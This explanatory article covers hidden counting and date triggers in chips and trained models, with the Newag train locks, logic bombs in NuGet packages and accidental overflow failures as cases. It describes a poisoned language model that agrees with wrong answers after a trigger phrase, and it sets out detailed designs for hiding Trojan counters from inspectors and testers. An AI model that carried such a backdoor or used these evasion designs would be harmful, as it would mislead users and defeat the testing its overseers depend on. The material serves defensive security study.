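# Hidden triggers in chips and trained models that activate after a set number of uses

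## What is a hidden trigger, and why can testing miss one that counts?

A backdoor is a hidden function that someone deliberately puts into a component to make it misbehave under a condition they choose. The component can be a chip, a program or a trained model, such as one that recognises images or writes text. The condition is called the trigger, and the misbehaviour is called the payload. Engineers call a backdoor in a circuit a hardware Trojan, and *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes it with the same two parts. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define a trojan in a model as a malicious change that alters the model's function in response to a signal from the attacker. They add that the trigger has to be rare in normal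 use, since users would otherwise get suspicious.

Suppose somebody at a factory alters the control program of an office coffee machine so that it brews 500 cups properly and then pours only cold water. The cold water is the payload, and the trigger is the count reaching 500. The machine has to store that count between cups, and information that a component keeps from one use to the next is called its state. Unplugging the machine may set the count back to zero, which is called a reset, so an office that unplugs it every evening might never set off the payload. If the machine stores the count in memory that survives a power cut, unplugging it does not reset the count.

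Ordinary coffee machines count cups too, usually to switch on a descaling light. The mechanism is the same as in a hidden trigger that counts uses, and only the purpose and secrecy differ. Anyone searching for hidden counters will therefore find many harmless ones. A harmless part that a detector flags as suspicious is called a false positive.

### Kinds of trigger

An input trigger fires when a chosen pattern appears in the data that the component receives, such as a particular number on a chip's input wires or a phrase in a prompt. A counting trigger fires after a set number of events, such as clock cycles, conversation turns or inferences (single runs of a model on an input). A date trigger fires when the component's clock shows a chosen date, so a tester can look for one by setting the clock forward. The tester has no similar way to advance a count that nobody knows about.

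Attackers can also combine conditions. An input pattern might work only after the ten-thousandth use, or a counter might advance only when a certain kind of input arrives. *TroPUF* (2026), a study of Trojans in circuits that turn tiny manufacturing differences into a fingerprint for each chip, includes a mixed trigger that requires three specific inputs in the right order and starts over after any deviation. It also tries a plain counter, which adds one at every start signal until it reaches a threshold, and an input trigger, which scrambles each input and compares the result with a hidden constant.

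Hardware engineers often sort triggers by whether they need memory. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* calls a Trojan combinational if it depends on signals that coincide at one moment, and sequential if it depends on events spread over several clock cycles. Every counter is sequential, and so is the three-input sequence in *TroPUF*, although it fires only if it receives the right inputs.

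An attacker's choice between a pattern and a count depends mostly on access. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bomberman*, a paper on finding counting triggers in chip designs, that a counting trigger requires no contact with the device after installation and no knowledge of the system that will contain it. An input trigger requires someone to get the input to the device later, which they take to rule out machines without a network connection. However, a counter gives the attacker less control, because it goes off in every copy that gets enough use, while a pattern can target one victim at a chosen moment.

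These triggers differ from a remote kill switch, which disables a device when a command arrives from outside. Many kill switches are not secret, such as the function that lets people lock a stolen phone. An owner can defeat a kill switch by cutting the connection that carries the command, but this does not stop a counter or a date trigger. An input trigger is close to a secret kill switch when the attacker sends the pattern over a network. But it responds to the pattern no matter who supplies it, so a customer's ordinary data could set it off by accident.

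### Chips and trained models

Designers describe a chip in a hardware description language, which resembles program code and specifies what each part of the circuit does. Software converts this text into logic gates and helps lay them out as a geometric plan, which a factory called a foundry makes in silicon. Most companies buy some of the text as ready-made design blocks (IP cores) for standard jobs such as encryption. Trippel and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical system on a chip would contain more than 90 blocks, including those a company reuses from its own designs. A Trojan in the text of one block ends up in the finished chip even if everybody at the later stages is honest. It also stays there, because people can't patch silicon as freely as they patch software.

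A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a program combines with an input to produce an output. During training, a program sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly. Developers often then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. After that, they normally fix the weights and use the same file of weights for every user. Using the model doesn't change this file, so a fixed model has nowhere of its own to keep a count from one use to the next.

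Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives an example of an input trigger in such a network. A small language model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But some of the training examples are poisoned, meaning that somebody altered or added them to teach the model a backdoor. These examples open with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and reward agreement with the user. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model answers Lima, unless the question starts with the phrase, in which case it agrees on Quito.

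Researchers describe a backdoor like this with two numbers. Attack success rate is how often the payload occurs when the trigger condition is met, and it measures the backdoor's strength. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger, and it measures how well hidden the backdoor is. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented* (2026) defines both formally for a backdoored model F′, where x is an ordinary input and τ(x) is that input with the trigger inserted. Attack success rate is the proportion of triggered test inputs for which F′(τ(x)) equals the output the attacker wanted, and clean accuracy is the proportion of clean inputs for which F′(x) equals the correct answer. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00, while clean accuracy is unchanged at about 0.88.

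A model's buyer can measure only clean accuracy, because measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger. Neither figure is very informative about a counting trigger unless the tester also reports how many times the component had already been used. A component with a hidden counter can have perfect clean accuracy until the count reaches the set number.

### The arithmetic of testing

Take an input trigger that fires by chance with probability p on each test, and let the tests be independent. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, and N tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one test finds it is therefore

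1 − (1 − p)^N.

The formula is common in testing for rare events. *COVERT* (2026), a method for testing off-the-shelf processors, applies it to the chance that at least one test program sets off a given event. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it to unwanted answers from language models. Both let the probability differ from one test to the next, so the formula multiplies one term per test instead of raising a single term to a power.

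If the trigger is a particular pattern of 24 bits and the tests are random, then p is 2^-24, or about one in 16.8 million, and a million tests have about a 5.8% chance of finding the trigger. About 50 million random tests would raise that chance to 95%, and a tester who tried every 24-bit pattern once would be certain to find it. *DETERRENT* (2022), a paper on choosing test patterns by machine learning, gives an example of similar size, in which a defender needs up to 20 million patterns to guarantee that an unknown trigger fires.

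A million tests cannot find a counter set to 2,000,000, but it is certain to fire on the 2,000,000th use unless someone resets it first. Spreading the tests over more machines does not help, because each copy keeps its own count.

| Tests | Chance of finding the 24-bit input trigger | Chance of finding the counter set to 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 on one copy | 5.8% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 on each of ten copies | 45% | 0 |
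| 2,000,000 on one copy, with a reset halfway | 11% | 0 |
| 2,000,000 on one copy, without a reset | 11% | 100% |

The testers in the second row do five times as much work as those in the last row and still learn nothing about the counter. Resetting a device between tests is good practice because it makes results repeatable, but in the third row it guarantees that the testers miss the trigger.

This comparison makes input triggers look a little easier to find than they are. Each additional bit in the pattern halves p, so random testing is also unlikely to find a long pattern. The phrase in Khilar's example consists of four tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) from a vocabulary of 49,152, and there are nearly 6 × 10^18 sequences of that length. Both kinds of trigger can go undetected through any practical number of random tests. After testing, the long pattern may never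 appear unless the attacker supplies it, while ordinary use is enough to bring the counter to its trigger value.

According to Trippel and colleagues, the simulations that designers run to check a chip typically last for millions of clock cycles. A finished chip with a one-gigahertz clock runs a million cycles in a thousandth of a second, so it runs for more cycles than those simulations covered almost as soon as someone switches it on.

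Language models have a similar gap. Jones and colleagues observe that evaluations usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. To address this, they estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it did not do so this time, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to a larger number. This works fairly well. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method needs small non-zero probabilities to extrapolate from, and it assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Until a counter reaches its set value, the probability that it triggers the behaviour is exactly zero on every query, so the method has nothing to extrapolate from.

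More generally, if a component can keep state, passing N uses does not show how it will behave on use N + 1. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, give a short proof. If the longest test in a finite set has N inputs, a machine can follow its specification for the first N inputs, depart from it afterwards, and still pass every test. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, recounts Edward Moore's 1956 result that no finite experiment on an unknown machine can single it out from all other machines. Observation can establish a minimum number of internal states but never a maximum. The extra states take up little room, because each additional yes/no variable can double the number of states, and 21 variables are enough to count past 2,000,000.

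Engineers rarely face a completely unknown machine, and a finite set of tests can be complete if the tester has good reason to assume something about the machine's internals. The classic assumption is a limit on the number of states, but the number of tests then grows exponentially with the number of states beyond those in the specification. Vaandrager and Melse propose a more generous assumption, that every state lies within a few steps of some situation the tester already knows how to reach. Many ordinary mistakes plausibly fit this assumption, but a counter set to 2,000,000 does not, because its last state is two million steps from the start.

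If a component keeps no state, or if a reset verifiably clears all of its state before every use, then use N + 1 is no different from use 1. Otherwise, ruling out a trigger that counts uses requires inspecting the component's internals. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) does this for industrial controllers, which run the same program repeatedly in cycles called scans. Its prover uses induction. It checks that a safety property holds for the first few scans, and then that whenever the property has held for that many scans in a row, it also holds for the next. The result covers every scan count, which no test run could. The method requires access to the program, and it rules out only the kinds of hidden function that the prover's properties describe.

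### Who could tamper

Potential attackers differ in which parts of a system they can access. For a counting trigger, it matters whether they can access a part that keeps state.

| Who | What they can reach | Does it include something that keeps state? |
|---|---|---|
| Designer at the chip company | The design text of the chip, including how the blocks connect | Yes |
| Block supplier | The inside of its own block and the signals that the customer connects to it | Yes |
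| Foundry | The layout and the silicon of the chips it makes | Yes |
| Data contributor | Some of the training examples, sometimes with their labels | No, only the weights, and those indirectly |
| Model publisher | The training data, the weights and any code that comes with the model | Yes, through the code |
| Reseller | The finished product, which it can alter or swap for another | Yes, for chips and for software |

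A designer in this table could be a corrupt company, but Trippel and colleagues also allow for a single rogue employee or an entire rogue team. The data contributor is the easiest role to take up, since developers train large models on text from the internet and anyone can publish a web page. It is also among the weakest because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, the usual poisoning backdoor requires control over some training data and, later, over the input that has to contain the pattern. An attacker can also get in through the training code, particularly if a company pays someone else to do the training, or through the third-party libraries that the code relies on.

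## Have counting triggers been found in real products?

Researchers have found counting triggers in software, and the closest match comes from a fleet of Polish trains whose manufacturer denies putting the trigger there. Date triggers are better established. One led to a guilty plea in a US court, and researchers have analyzed others in published software packages. For chips, the best-known public accusation concerns secret access rather than counting, and the manufacturer disputes it. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a counting trigger in a commercial chip, or a malicious trigger of any kind in the weights of a model in everyday use.

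### The Newag trains

Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator, runs eleven Impuls 45WE trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag. These trains need a major overhaul after a million kilometres. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the contract to overhaul all eleven for about $5.5 million, about $750,000 less than Newag's bid. In spring 2022 SPS reassembled the first train, following Newag's 20,000-page manual. The onboard computer showed that the train was ready to run, but no voltage reached the motors. The same thing happened with the second train. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the manual does not mention one.

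SPS then hired security researchers from Dragon Sector, a Polish team known for hacking competitions. They had no documentation for the computer, so they found a debugging interface and used it to copy the computer's memory byte by byte. They compared trains that ran with trains that didn't, and noticed values that were set in one group and zero in the other. They changed these values and got a train moving at 8:42 one morning, 48 minutes before the arrival of a delegation from the operator, which had been about to cancel SPS's contract.

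They took months more to work out why the trains had stopped. They analysed the software of 29 trains and found locks or other undocumented features in all but five. The conditions varied from train to train. Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, describes the 21-day condition below, and BadCyber describes the others.

| Reported condition for a lock | What the software has to keep track of |
|---|---|
| At least 10 days inside the mapped area of certain workshops | Location and a number of days |
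| More than 21 days without moving | A number of days |
| A million kilometres travelled | Distance |
| A replaced part | The original part's serial number |
| A date in late November 2021 or after | Nothing except the current date |

The first three depend on a running total, so they are counting triggers, at least in part. The mileage lock is the clearest example, since the total only goes up and any train that stays in service long enough will reach the limit. The count of idle days is less typical, because a train that runs every day keeps the total near zero. No amount of test running would set off that lock, but an overhaul easily takes longer than 21 days. Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), the company's own account of the affair, gives the time allowed for each train as 60 working days.

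A lock based only on idle days would also trigger during a long stay in Newag's own workshop, but a lock tied to mapped areas can avoid this. One of the areas in the code did belong to Newag, but the lock required an extra setting there, which BadCyber presumes was for testing.

The date lock contained a programming mistake. It checked separately whether the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The operator had planned to send the train for servicing in November 2021, but it went in early and returned to service only in January 2022, when the lock did not trigger because the month was 1. On 21 November 2022 all three conditions were met, and the computer reported a compressor failure, although mechanics could find nothing wrong with the compressor. Under these checks, the train should recover on 1 December, because 1 is less than 21, and fail again from 21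 December until New Year. Woźniak reports this pattern, which a mechanical fault is unlikely to produce, for the train, number 31WE-015.

Woźniak also explains that the controllers kept the lock values in NVRAM, a type of memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off. Switching a train off and on would therefore not have cleared them. The program is stored separately, in flash memory. The researchers changed only the lock values, because a changed program would have needed certification before the train could legally return to public tracks. They left 31WE-015 unrepaired because its lock read the date and had no stored value to change.

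Some of the other features look like tools for managing the locks. BadCyber describes a sequence of button presses in the cab that released a locked train. After the press reported that SPS had got an Impuls running, the trains received a software update that removed this option. On one train, the onboard computer also sent the status of the lock to a device with a mobile-phone modem. When the researchers removed the device, everything on the train still worked.

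Newag denies introducing anything to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. It says SPS took on the overhaul without the required software licence and technical resources, then paid hackers to break into a safety system, which could have caused many kinds of anomalies. Newag also argues that it had no motive, since maintenance makes up about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation with buyers of new trains. Railway Technology quotes the company's president, Zbigniew Konieczek, suggesting that competitors had interfered with the software.

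This suggestion is hard to reconcile with Newag's lawsuit, at least if the competitor is supposed to be SPS. According to Woźniak, Newag states in the suit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software, and that changing a value in the controller's memory made it possible to unlock the trains. This claim supports Newag's legal argument. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program (turn it back into something readable) to correct errors, and Newag argues that the ruling doesn't protect the researchers because they corrected none. But if they installed no modified software, they did not write the locks. Another outsider could in principle have written them, but would have needed access to trains belonging to several operators and a reason to lock them in workshops that compete with Newag's.

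The argument about motive isn't very strong either, because even a small share of Newag's revenue could be worth defending. Sergiusz Bazański (q3k), one of the researchers, writes in *We've not been trained for this* that operators told parliamentary meetings they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes. RollingStock World reports that SPS faced a contractual penalty of more than 2 million złoty (about €0.5 million) over trains it could not start. Woźniak reports that CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer security incidents, found the researchers' conclusions trustworthy.

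Newag's best technical evidence is an audit that it commissioned from an expert at a research institution. wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki* reports the company as saying that the audit did not confirm the alleged mechanisms. This result would carry real weight if the expert examined the same copies of the software that Dragon Sector took from the locked trains. The choice of copies matters because almost every train had a different version, according to BadCyber, and the update that removed the button sequence shows that versions changed after the story broke.

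The courts have not settled the dispute. *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (Spider's Web, March 2026) described two suits by Newag against SPS and members of Dragon Sector. Newag is seeking more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, largely for harm to its reputation. A court could easily rule on copyright without deciding who wrote the locks.

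Spider's Web also reports that the competition authority opened an inquiry into Newag's market practices. Newag says the same authority declined to start antitrust proceedings in 2022. By December 2024, q3k counted six official investigations, two of them criminal. In Do Rzeczy's *Polska firma chce odebrania immunitetu poseł Matysiak*, Newag says an investigation is still under way and nobody has formally accused any of its employees. The company has tried to sue Paulina Matysiak, a member of parliament who raised the matter there. wPolityce's *Chcą odebrać immunitet Matysiak!* reports that a court in Tarnów rejected the suit because of Matysiak's parliamentary immunity, which Newag has asked parliament to lift.

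There is strong evidence that the locks existed, but the evidence of who put them there is circumstantial, though most of it points to the same party. If the locks were deliberate, they were backdoors in the ordinary sense, and the mileage lock is about the closest publicly documented example to a textbook counting trigger.

### Delayed payloads in other software

David Tinley, a contractor who built automated spreadsheets for Siemens in Pennsylvania, hid code in them that made them malfunction after a certain date. Siemens did not know the cause, so it kept asking Tinley to fix them. He pleaded guilty in 2019 and was sentenced to six months in prison. Security specialists call this kind of hidden code a logic bomb, particularly when an insider plants it.

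Outsiders can plant delayed payloads too, by publishing useful code and waiting for other people to build it into their products. In November 2025 the security company Socket reported nine malicious packages on NuGet, a public library of ready-made code for Microsoft's .NET platform. A single account had published them in 2023 and 2024, and users had downloaded them nearly 9,500 times. Most were for working with databases, and they did what they advertised. The hidden code was set to start on 8 August 2027 in some packages and on 29 November 2028 in others.

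After that date, each database query has a 20% chance of shutting down the whole program. On average, a program would crash on its fifth query, and it would have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of getting through ten. A busy server would crash within seconds. Because the crashes are random, they look like the result of an unreliable system, and by 2027 the programmer who chose the package may well have left the company.

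A tester could expose these triggers by setting the clock forward and running a few dozen queries. This method would partly fail on another of the nine packages, Sharp7Extend, which targets software that communicates with industrial controllers. Its random crashes start immediately and stop after 6 June 2028, so a tester who set the clock to 2029 would not see them. A second payload makes most commands that write data to the controller fail silently, but it starts only after 30 to 90 minutes, so a quick check after installation would miss it.

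None of these packages counts uses, but they are good evidence that attackers are willing to wait years for a payload. People sometimes doubt that anyone would bother with a slow counter because they think attackers would not wait that long.

### Counters that fail by accident

In November 2019 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) warned customers that some of its solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation (3 years, 270 days and 8 hours). Neither the drive nor its data would be recoverable. The company called this a firmware defect and issued an update.

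The number is 2^15, which strongly suggests an overflow. A 16-bit register can hold 2^16, or 65,536, patterns. If the program also represents negative numbers, it uses half of the patterns for them, and the largest number left is 2^15 − 1, or 32,767. In binary this is a zero followed by fifteen ones. Adding one turns it into a one followed by fifteen zeros, which means −32,768 under the usual convention for negative numbers. A drive that has run for almost four years then has a negative recorded age, and any later step that relies on a positive age can go wrong.

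From the outside, this failure looks the same as a counting trigger that keeps its count through a power cut. Drives installed on the same day will fail at almost the same time, so a system that keeps its second copy of the data on a drive of the same age can lose both copies.

Other overflows do clear on a reset. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that the generator control units on a Boeing 787 could all shut down after 248 days of continuous power. A counter that counts hundredths of a second reaches 2^31 in that time. The agency told airlines to switch the power off and on again at least every 120 days.

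The count at which a device fails doesn't reliably show whether the failure was accidental or deliberate. In March 2020 HPE warned that a second group of drives would fail at 40,000 hours, which looks very much like a number somebody picked. But Dell, which also sold affected drives, traced the fault to an off-by-one error in the limit used to check a position in a buffer. An attacker could also choose a power of two, such as 32,768, in the hope that investigators would blame an overflow.

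Investigators therefore have to look at the code that runs when the count reaches the limit. An overflow needs no instruction that compares the count with 32,768, because the failure follows from the size of the register. A planted trigger normally needs a comparison with a chosen value, followed by code that exists only to cause the payload. The researchers describe both in the Newag software, along with the coordinates of competitors' workshops and a false report of a broken compressor. A careless programmer could write the faulty date comparison by accident, but probably wouldn't include the coordinates by accident.

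A counter can be deliberate without being hidden, and many manufacturers tell customers about the ones they install. Some inkjet printers estimate how much waste ink has gone into an absorbent pad, then stop printing and display a message when the pad should be full. Many solid-state drives report the percentage of their rated life used. In drives that follow the common NVMe standard, this figure can exceed 100, and reaching 100 does not mean that the drive has failed.

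The Impuls trains also have a disclosed counter of this kind, since operators know that an overhaul is required at a million kilometres, and they plan and pay for it. The lock that BadCyber describes at the same mileage is different because the operator had no warning of it and the computer reported it as a breakdown. Customers may dislike a printer that stops at a fixed limit, but they can find out about the limit before they buy it.

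### Chips and trained models

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a chip that customers program themselves and that its maker also sold for military use. They extracted a secret key by measuring tiny variations in the chip's electrical behaviour. They said an attacker with the key could get past the chip's protections and read or change the customer's design. They argued that someone had deliberately built this access into the silicon.

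Microsemi, which made the chip, replied that it had not designed in any feature that would let someone bypass a customer's security. It said the researchers were describing an internal facility for factory tests and failure analysis, which it disabled in all the devices it shipped. Other security researchers also thought a leftover debugging feature was likelier than sabotage. An undocumented way in is a security problem whatever its purpose, but the one claimed here requires an attacker to connect to the chip and supply the key, and it doesn't involve a count.

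Researchers built the counting Trojans in the literature, such as the one in *TroPUF*, for their own experiments. The model in Khilar's study, which agrees with wrong answers after a set phrase, was also built for an experiment. Criminals have sold tampered hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency, so altered electronics do reach customers, but those cases do not confirm a counter in the silicon of a mass-market chip.

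This is probably not very reassuring. The Newag locks were discovered because several expensive trains stopped at an awkward moment and a workshop facing large penalties was willing to pay for months of analysis. The researchers could also copy the program out and read it. Few owners would analyze a failed chip that thoroughly when they could replace it, and most people who get one strange answer from a language model will assume it made an ordinary mistake.

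## How does a circuit count uses and act on the total?

A counting trigger needs very little hardware. Trippel and colleagues list a register that stores the total, an amount to add each time, and an event that causes the addition. A comparator checks the total against a value the attacker chose and signals the payload when the two match.

The register is a row of flip-flops, small circuits that each store one bit, a 0 or a 1. Three flip-flops can store eight values, from 000 to 111. Suppose a trigger starts at 000, adds one at each event, and has a comparator that checks for 101, five in binary. The comparator is a few logic gates that output 1 only when all three bits match. The chip works normally for the first four events, while the comparator outputs 0, and the payload starts when the output changes to 1 on the fifth. A trigger can also count down from a chosen number and fire at zero.

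A counter can track almost any event that changes the voltage on a wire. It usually counts ticks of the chip's clock, but it can also count interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and deal with something such as a keystroke. The example counter in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* responds to two of the chip's internal signals. The *TroPUF* counter adds up start signals, which correspond to actual uses, whatever the inputs contain.

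### A definition with two properties

Trippel and colleagues define a counting trigger by its behaviour before it fires, because registers, adders and comparators are common in ordinary circuits and do little to identify a trigger. Before the trigger fires, its register never repeats a value unless someone resets the system, and it never runs through all its possible values. The three-bit trigger above fits this definition because, while dormant, it goes from 000 to 100 without repeating a value and never reaches 110 or 111.

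The reasoning behind the first property is that when a register returns to an earlier value, it loses its record of the events in between, so it is no longer getting steadily closer to firing. The second holds because some value has to set off the payload. If a register has held every value it can store and the chip has behaved correctly throughout, none of those values is the trigger.

Together, the two properties limit how long a trigger can stay dormant. A register of n bits has 2^n possible values, at least one of which is the trigger value. Before the trigger fires, the register can hold at most 2^n − 1 different values, including its starting value. It can't repeat any of them, so the trigger fires on event number 2^n − 1 at the latest. An attacker who wants a longer delay needs more bits or rarer events.

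The definition excludes some triggers that count in the everyday sense. The Newag lock that waited for 21 idle days does not meet it, because the total returns to zero whenever the train moves. *Trigger Circuit of Hardware Trojan Based on Up/Down Counter* (Huang, Yao and Luo, 2015) proposes a trigger that, on a strict reading, does not meet it either, because its count can run backwards and return the register to earlier values. Counting backwards gives the attacker more control, and the trigger takes up less area than one with a 32-bit counter. The definition is also too broad in one respect, since a harmless counter of operating hours has both properties until it overflows. The detector that Trippel and colleagues built on the definition therefore flags some harmless counters.

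### How long a register lasts

At 100 million clock cycles per second, a modest speed for a modern chip, a 20-bit register that advances every cycle runs through its values in about a hundredth of a second. That is just over a million cycles, so a simulation of a million cycles would end before the count did. A 32-bit register takes 43 seconds, and a 48-bit register takes nearly 33 days. Each additional bit doubles the delay, so an attacker can extend it from a hundredth of a second to a month by adding 28 flip-flops.

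A register takes much longer to reach its limit when it counts uses instead of clock cycles. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) measured the speed of two image classifiers on a chip with a 100 MHz clock. A small network that reads handwritten digits processed 737,655 images a second, and a larger one that sorts photographs into ten classes processed 1,995. The table applies these speeds to registers that count to their limit without a break.

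| Register | Clock cycles | Inferences, digit reader | Inferences, photograph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 0.01 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 32 bits | 43 seconds | 97 minutes | 25 days |
| 48 bits | 33 days | 12 years | about 4,500 years |

The photograph classifier uses about 50,000 clock cycles per image, so a trigger that counts inferences needs about 16 fewer bits than one that counts cycles for the same delay. The counter can be even smaller in a device that people operate by hand. If a door lock opens 200 times a day, a 16-bit counter takes almost 11 months to fill.

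Ahmed and colleagues also built and ran an inference counter. They started from FINN, a free tool that converts a trained neural network into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip whose logic customers can configure themselves. Their attacker can modify FINN but has no access to the customer's model or training data. The altered tool adds a counter and a payload to the circuit's last layer, which computes a score for each class, and leaves the customer's weights unchanged. *HAMLOCK* (2025), which splits a backdoor between a model and its hardware, also suggests a simple inference counter as one possible trigger.

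The trigger in *FINN-Tro* has two modes. In the periodic mode, the payload affects every Nth inference, and the counter restarts each time. In the persistent mode, the Nth inference also sets an extra bit that stays on, so the payload affects every inference from then on. Without that bit, a counter that kept counting would move past the trigger value and the payload would stop.

Ahmed and colleagues set N to 5 in their experiments. The most damaging payload raised the score of one class so much that the network always chose it. In the persistent mode, this cut accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12% on digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on photographs, about the same as giving one answer every time on a ten-class test. The periodic mode did less damage because four out of five answers were unaffected. With a trigger on every thousandth inference, accuracy could fall by at most 0.1 percentage points,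 too little for a buyer to notice in an ordinary accuracy test.

FINN's checks missed all of this because they compare the circuit's output with the model's on a single input and reset the circuit for each check, so the counter never got near 5. Five inputs in a row without a reset would have set off the payload. This is a weakness in one tool's checking procedure, and it doesn't show that a small counter is hard to find. The additions were also visible in the number of flip-flops, which rose by up to 7.49% in the digit reader and 3.98% in the larger network. But a customer who has only the finished circuit has no clean version to compare it with.

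### Six variants and what they hide

A register that goes up by one at every clock tick is easy to recognize. Trippel and colleagues work out how an attacker could make the same function less obvious by changing the step, the timing of the events or the number of registers, which gives six variants.

| Variant | What the stored values do | What this hides from an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| One register, even steps, regular events | Rise by the same amount at a steady pace | Only the purpose, since harmless counters do the same |
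| One register, even steps, irregular events | Rise by the same amount at unpredictable moments | The delay, which the clock speed no longer determines |
| One register, uneven steps, regular events | Change at a steady pace in no visible order | The fact that the register is counting |
| One register, uneven steps, irregular events | Change at unpredictable moments in no visible order | Both the counting and the delay |
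| Several registers of the same kind | Repeat in each register, but not in the combination | The connection between the registers and the length of the combined count |
| Several registers of different kinds | Repeat in each register, in differing ways | The same, and any resemblance between the registers |

A counter can advance in uneven steps if its count is encrypted, so that successive values look random but still follow a fixed sequence. The steps can also depend on the chip's normal work. One design increases its count by the last four bits of the processor's program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction. An inspector looking for the typical circuit that adds one and carries to the next digit won't find it in such a counter.

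A car's odometer shows why spreading the count over several registers helps hide it. Someone who watched only one wheel of a six-digit odometer would see it repeat values and run through all ten digits, so they would not suspect it under either part of the definition. The six wheels together don't repeat a reading for a million kilometres. In a chip, some of the registers that hold the count can be ones the design needs anyway, so the attacker adds less hardware. To find such a trigger, an inspector has to consider combinations of registers, and the number of combinations grows quickly unless the wiring rules most of them out.

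These disguises make planning harder for the attacker too. If the step depends on which instruction is running and the event depends on how often the processor is interrupted, the attacker can only estimate when the trigger will fire, and it will fire at different times in two copies of the same chip. This may not matter to an attacker who only wants products to fail eventually, but it is a serious problem if the failures have to come after the warranty ends or during a particular month.

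### Keeping the count without power

Ordinary registers lose their contents when the power goes off, so a 48-bit cycle counter that takes 33 days to fill will fire only in a device that runs that long without losing power, which is normal for a server but unusual for a laptop. To count use over a device's whole life, the trigger has to store its total in non-volatile memory, such as the NVRAM that kept the lock values on the Newag trains.

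Flash, a common type of non-volatile memory, wears out with repeated writing. In *An Attack and a Defence in the Context of Hardware Security*, Imeson (2013) considers a trigger meant to fire after one year of operation and assumes that each bit survives 10,000 writes. The last bit of a binary number changes each time the number increases by one, so the stored total can increase at most 10,000 times, or about once every 52 minutes over a year.

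The trigger can do this with two counters. An ordinary register counts clock cycles for 52 minutes, adds one to the total in flash memory, and starts again. Fourteen bits of flash are enough for the total, because they can hold 16,384 different values. A power cut then erases at most 52 minutes of progress. But if the device never runs for 52 minutes without interruption, the total never increases, so regular power resets are a possible defence. The attacker could save the total every second instead, but would then need at least 3,154 bits of flash to spread out the wear. Flash looks different from ordinary logic, so a block that size would be easier to spot under a microscope.

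### Random timers

Imeson's solution replaces the ordinary register with chance. Suppose somebody rolls a die repeatedly and makes a pencil mark for each six. They will reach 100 marks after about 600 rolls, usually between 490 and 710. An interruption loses them only the roll in progress, because the marks are on paper and earlier rolls don't affect later ones.

The chip keeps a running total in flash memory. On each attempt, it compares a string of r random bits with a fixed string of the same length. The strings match with probability p = 1/2^r, and each match adds one to the total. The trigger fires after k matches, which takes k/p attempts on average. When p is small, the standard deviation is about (√k)/p, or 1/√k of the average.

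This formula explains why the trigger waits for many matches. With k = 1, the spread of the delay is as large as its average, and the trigger has a 9.5% chance of firing within the first tenth of that average. Anyone who tested 100 chips for that long would almost certainly see at least one fail. With k = 100, the spread is a tenth of the average.

For the one-year trigger, Imeson uses 27 random bits and 8,498 matches on a chip with a 1 GHz clock. Each attempt takes about 28 microseconds and about one in 134 million succeeds, so there is roughly one match an hour. The standard deviation of the firing time is just under four days. Imeson says more than 99.5% of chips fire within ten days of the one-year mark, but a normal distribution with this standard deviation gives about 98.8%. The timer is precise either way. A ten-day test has practically no chance of setting off the trigger, because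 it would produce about 230 matches on average, far fewer than the 8,498 needed.

The design needs the same 14 bits of flash as the two-counter version, but a power cut now delays the attacker by 28 microseconds instead of up to 52 minutes. The published version of this work, *Non-Deterministic Timers for Hardware Trojan Activation* (Imeson, Nejati and colleagues, 2016), also describes a timer that is practical with only a few bits of non-volatile memory.

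The random bits come from tiny irregularities in the timing of small oscillators on the chip. Designers' simulations leave these irregularities out. In the simulation that Imeson shows, the oscillators run in step and the supposedly random bit is always 0, so simulating the design for longer would never make the trigger fire. But the register that holds the total is ordinary digital memory, and Trippel and colleagues point out that their method can find it.

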